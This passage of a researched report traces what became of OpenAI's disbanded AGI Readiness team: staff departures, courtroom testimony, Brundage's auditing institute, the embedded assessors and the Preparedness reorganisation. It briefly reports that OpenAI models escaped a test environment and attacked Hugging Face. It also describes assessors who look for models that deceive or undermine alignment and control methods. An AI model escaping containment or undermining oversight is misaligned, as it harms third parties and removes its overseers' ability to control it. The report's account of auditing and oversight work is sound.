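She was glad that the company had supported what she called a "neglected, slightly weird kind of policy research", and it broke her heart a little that she couldn't continue it there. She was unsettled by changes over the previous year and by the loss of so many people who had shaped the culture. She reminded her colleagues that the mission was not simply to build AGI, and asked them to take seriously the possibility that OpenAI's approach to safety wouldn't be enough for the far more powerful systems that might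 arrive within the decade.

Her account is the best evidence from the time that moving people to other teams did not preserve all of their work. It is one person's experience, and the economists at least had an obvious team to join. But she had worked on several of the team's less conventional subjects, such as digital sentience, which a company would be less likely to fund for commercial reasons.

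Ngo resigned on November 13, three weeks after Brundage's announcement. In a message quoted by Data Center Dynamics, he wrote that there was "no single main driver" and that he still had many unanswered questions about the past twelve months, which made it harder for him to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long term. He didn't list the events he had in mind, but they probably included the board's firing of Altman almost exactly a year earlier.

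Ngo said OpenAI's original mission was to make AGI "go well". He thought the company was well on track to make AGI, but had gradually realized that it was much harder to help AGI go well, especially to help prevent risks to humanity's existence. Transformer noted that his message wasn't entirely negative, since he had "really enjoyed" his time there. Neither publication quotes him on the end of AGI Readiness.

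Ngo was more specific in a later comment on an online forum, where people were discussing whether he and Brundage had resigned over OpenAI's safety policies. He wrote that he had left in significant part because he thought the company's leadership was untrustworthy, and that bad safety policies were not a significant factor. He found it hard to know which safety policies an AI company should adopt, and he thought many of the ones safety advocates had pushed for, including some of his own, were mostly "kayfabe", a professional wrestling term for keeping up a pretense. He did want OpenAI to have better security, but he wrote that if that had been his reason for leaving, he would have tried harder to find out what protections it already had and raised specific objections before he left.

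The disagreement was partly about terminology. Ngo considered the agreements that stopped former staff from criticizing OpenAI a governance issue, but accepted that others could reasonably call them a safety policy. He was also explaining only his own decision to leave, and Brundage did not give distrust of the leadership as a reason for his.

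## Where the people and the projects went

Rosie Campbell testified about the end of AGI Readiness on May 7, 2026, as a witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk had started OpenAI with Altman and others in 2015 and later founded a rival, xAI. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business that enriched its insiders. His lawyers used several witnesses, including Campbell, to argue that the company had neglected its mission.

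Campbell testified that she belonged to OpenAI's "Readiness Team" in 2024, according to The Mendocino Voice, which confirms her membership. She said the team thought about the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and worried especially about "concentrations of power", in which a few companies would control a disproportionate share of AI capability. None of the team's best-known papers is mainly about that danger.

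She said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve the team. Its members could look for other jobs at the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. Brundage had written that his staff would move to other teams, which sounds more settled than what she described. She testified that about half the team left OpenAI instead, according to Sarkari Forms' *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a repost of Business Insider's report on the trial.

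Her estimate seems to be the only public figure for what happened to the staff. She gave it about a year and a half after the team was disbanded. The team's size is unknown, so "half" could mean a handful of people or more than a dozen.

Not all of her testimony helped Musk. She said that xAI probably had a weaker approach to safety than OpenAI. She had also signed the November 2023 letter calling for Altman's return, though she told the jury she did so because she feared that OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Under cross-examination she agreed that commercial AI products needed a great deal of computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." OpenAI could hardly build AGI without that computing power, but on her reading the mission also includes work that needs little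 of it, such as policy research.

The press reports contain two mistakes about dates. According to Business Insider, Campbell said that OpenAI already had two long-term safety teams, including hers, when she arrived in 2021. She first worked on safety policies for the API, and neither Superalignment nor the name AGI Readiness existed until at least 2023. The Mendocino Voice reports that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would also disband Superalignment, but it had already done so in May. Reporters may have compressed what she said, so these mistakes are weak evidence that she misremembered.

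KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. According to Feedbagel's *Musk v. Altman trial closing arguments reveal weak case*, the jurors unanimously found that Musk had waited too long to sue. They didn't have to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so the verdict isn't evidence for or against what Campbell said about the safety teams.

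### Who left and who stayed

Of the four people known to have been on the team, Brundage, Campbell and Steven Adler left OpenAI by the end of 2024. The fourth, Pamela Mishkin, was due to move under Ronnie Chatterji with the other economists, and it is unclear how long she stayed. Three out of four is more than Campbell's half, but these names are a biased sample because journalists write about resignations from OpenAI and rarely about transfers within it.

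Campbell became managing director of Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. She had worked on the same question at OpenAI. Adler started a newsletter, Clear-Eyed AI, and has kept writing about safety at AI companies.

It is less certain that Richard Ngo and Yonadav Shavit were members of the team. Ngo became an independent researcher. Shavit later worked on national security policy at OpenAI, though he may have taken that job before the team ended.

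Lama Ahmad, who led the expert red teaming of GPT-4, is the clearest example of someone who stayed and continued the work that Policy Research began. By November 2026 she was OpenAI's "frontier assurances lead", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and was publicly defending the company's new arrangements for outside assessors. But there is no good evidence that she was ever on AGI Readiness.

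The same is true of David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026. He co-authored the 2023 paper on AI agents, but so did people from other teams.

### Brundage's institute

In 2025 Brundage co-founded the nonprofit he had planned, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). It launched publicly on January 15, 2026, with him as executive director. He also became a fellow at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, and advises the research groups Epoch AI and RAND, according to IFP's *Miles Brundage*.

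AVERI promotes independent audits of the companies that build the most capable AI, but it doesn't plan to become an auditing firm. "We're a think tank," Brundage told Fortune. He expected existing accounting and testing firms, or new startups, to do most of the auditing. At its launch AVERI had raised $7.5 million toward a goal of $13 million, enough to pay 14 staff for two years.

When Brundage left OpenAI, he hadn't decided whether to accept its offer of funding and API credits. *The Launch of AVERI* does not list OpenAI among the institute's donors, which include the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, several smaller organizations and individuals, and some current and former employees of AI companies, none of them executives. No donor provides a majority of the money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had offered credits for using their models. Declining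 OpenAI's money addresses most of his concern about bias, but one donor, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI and could gain business if audits became common.

None of the six colleagues Brundage named at AVERI's launch is known to have been a member of the AGI Readiness team. But the institute's founding paper, which has 48 authors, lists Adler and Girish Sastry among them. Sastry had worked with Brundage on the DALL-E 2 card and the paper on computing power.

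### What an audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a rigorous check by an outside party of a developer's safety and security claims. The auditor also compares the company's systems and practices with relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". Such an audit goes well beyond the external red teaming that Brundage's staff helped to start, in which OpenAI chose the testers, gave them a model and wrote up the results itself.

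They argue that publishing more information can't replace audits. Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, such as how they protect a model from theft, and outsiders often lack the expertise to interpret the rest. Financial auditors deal with this problem by reading confidential records and publishing conclusions that others can rely on.

The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

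- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks;
- unintended behavior by the AI system;
- theft of models or user data;
- social harms, such as addiction to AI.

An auditor would look at the whole company, because a model can do harm before anyone outside has used it. For example, a company may give a new model to its own engineers months before release, and a test of the public version would miss any harm it did in that time. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) also discusses this shift from auditing models to auditing the organizations that build them.

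Brundage and colleagues describe four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust. At the first, which matches the best existing practice, outside experts test a system with limited access and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential material and assess risks across the company. The paper recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company, which might give rival countries enough confidence to sign an agreement on AI. Brundage wrote in his farewell post that AI companies can't check their rivals' claims about safety, and the higher levels are an attempt to solve that problem.

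An audit can also go out of date within days, because companies constantly change their models and the software around them. The paper therefore recommends combining occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring, and attaching conditions to each finding so that the finding lapses when those conditions no longer hold.

The hardest problem may be the auditors' incentives. If a company pays its auditor and can choose another one next year, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts that would stop companies from shopping around, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms, and other ways of paying for the work. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. These are sensible safeguards, but most of them need a law or an agreement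 across the industry, which a think tank can argue for but not impose.

### OpenAI admits outside assessors

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which AVERI had endorsed. From 2028, the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

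On September 12, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to check that a slowdown in AI development was real. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Both wrote after news that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

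OpenAI named its first four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They were the research organizations Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, and the company Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Each has a limited task. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the methods meant to align or control them. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception, and METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

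Some researchers thought this fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

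In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was pleased with the choice of assessors but agreed that OpenAI had not kept Altman's commitment. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo has stronger terms. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but can't ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can also explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

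Fuller access would also put auditors' independence at risk. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called seating auditors among employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, warned that the staff become almost friends with the auditors. Brundage gave much the same reason for leaving OpenAI. But Chiodo also argued that auditors need access to people more than documents, so keeping them at a distance isn't a solution either.

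AVERI is not one of the four assessors, which fits its decision not to be an auditing firm, but all of them except Goodfire employ people who co-wrote its founding paper. The assessors' work at OpenAI includes some of what the paper recommends, such as access to unreleased models and training data. But it is much narrower than an audit of the whole company, because it concentrates on alignment and safeguards and leaves out most questions of security and management.

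In December, the White House said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would hire external auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Brundage had argued for roughly this all year. It is hard to say how much he contributed, because the Hugging Face attack and Amodei's proposal put far more visible pressure on the companies.

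### Mission Alignment and the economists

The projects that stayed at OpenAI are harder to follow. Brundage said some would go to Mission Alignment, a team led by Joshua Achiam that Altman had announced in September 2024 to promote the company's mission. OpenAI had disbanded that team by February 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist", and by August he had left OpenAI, TNW reported.

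Achiam's team, which was supposed to continue some of AGI Readiness's work, lasted less than a year and a half. Since Brundage never named the projects he was handing over, outsiders can't tell whether the team finished them, dropped them or passed them on again. It had only seven people and a mission of its own to promote, so it probably couldn't have taken on much.

Economic research did better. It had a senior sponsor, Chatterji, and papers kept coming out. In September 2025, he and his colleagues released *How People Use ChatGPT*, which examined a large sample of conversations and found that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. The study addressed a different kind of question from the one Mishkin and her co-authors had asked about jobs in 2023.

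The group's independence soon came into dispute. WIRED reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, an economist who had worked on the ChatGPT study, had quit that September. In a parting message, he told colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for OpenAI. People close to the group told WIRED that the company had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded in a memo to staff that OpenAI should work on solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them, because it was itself releasing the technology. A spokesperson said the team's work was rigorous and that OpenAI had broadened its economic research since hiring Chatterji.

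Cunningham's complaint is more serious than Brundage's. Brundage objected to the burden of having his work reviewed, whereas Cunningham thought commercial interests were affecting the research itself. The evidence is one economist's message and some anonymous sources. Kwon's memo can be read either as a call to be more useful or as a polite way of discouraging bad news. It is also unclear whether the economists had more freedom under Brundage. OpenAI let them publish their 2023 paper, but it had much less at stake then.

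### The dispute over Preparedness

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI also reorganized its Preparedness team, and the Financial Times reported that this was the end of the team. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW on August 18, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The spokesperson said that OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

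Both sides accept that the work is now divided by subject, so they mostly disagree about what counts as a team. OpenAI had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February to lead Preparedness, but he moved to a narrower job on the implications of self-improving AI.

TNW called this the third safety structure that OpenAI had taken apart, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. It also gave a reasonable argument for the change. A central risk team's warnings can go unread, and specialists who sit with the engineers may find it easier to get problems fixed. But then no single group is responsible for overall risk.

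This argument applies less well to AGI Readiness. People working on cyber or biological risks have an obvious group of engineers to join, while a question such as how the world should prepare for AGI doesn't belong to any product or model. OpenAI also still acts on the dangers that Preparedness was set up to measure. In early August, days after the reported breakup, it slowed work on its next model because the model's cyber capabilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. OpenAI has not said who made that decision.
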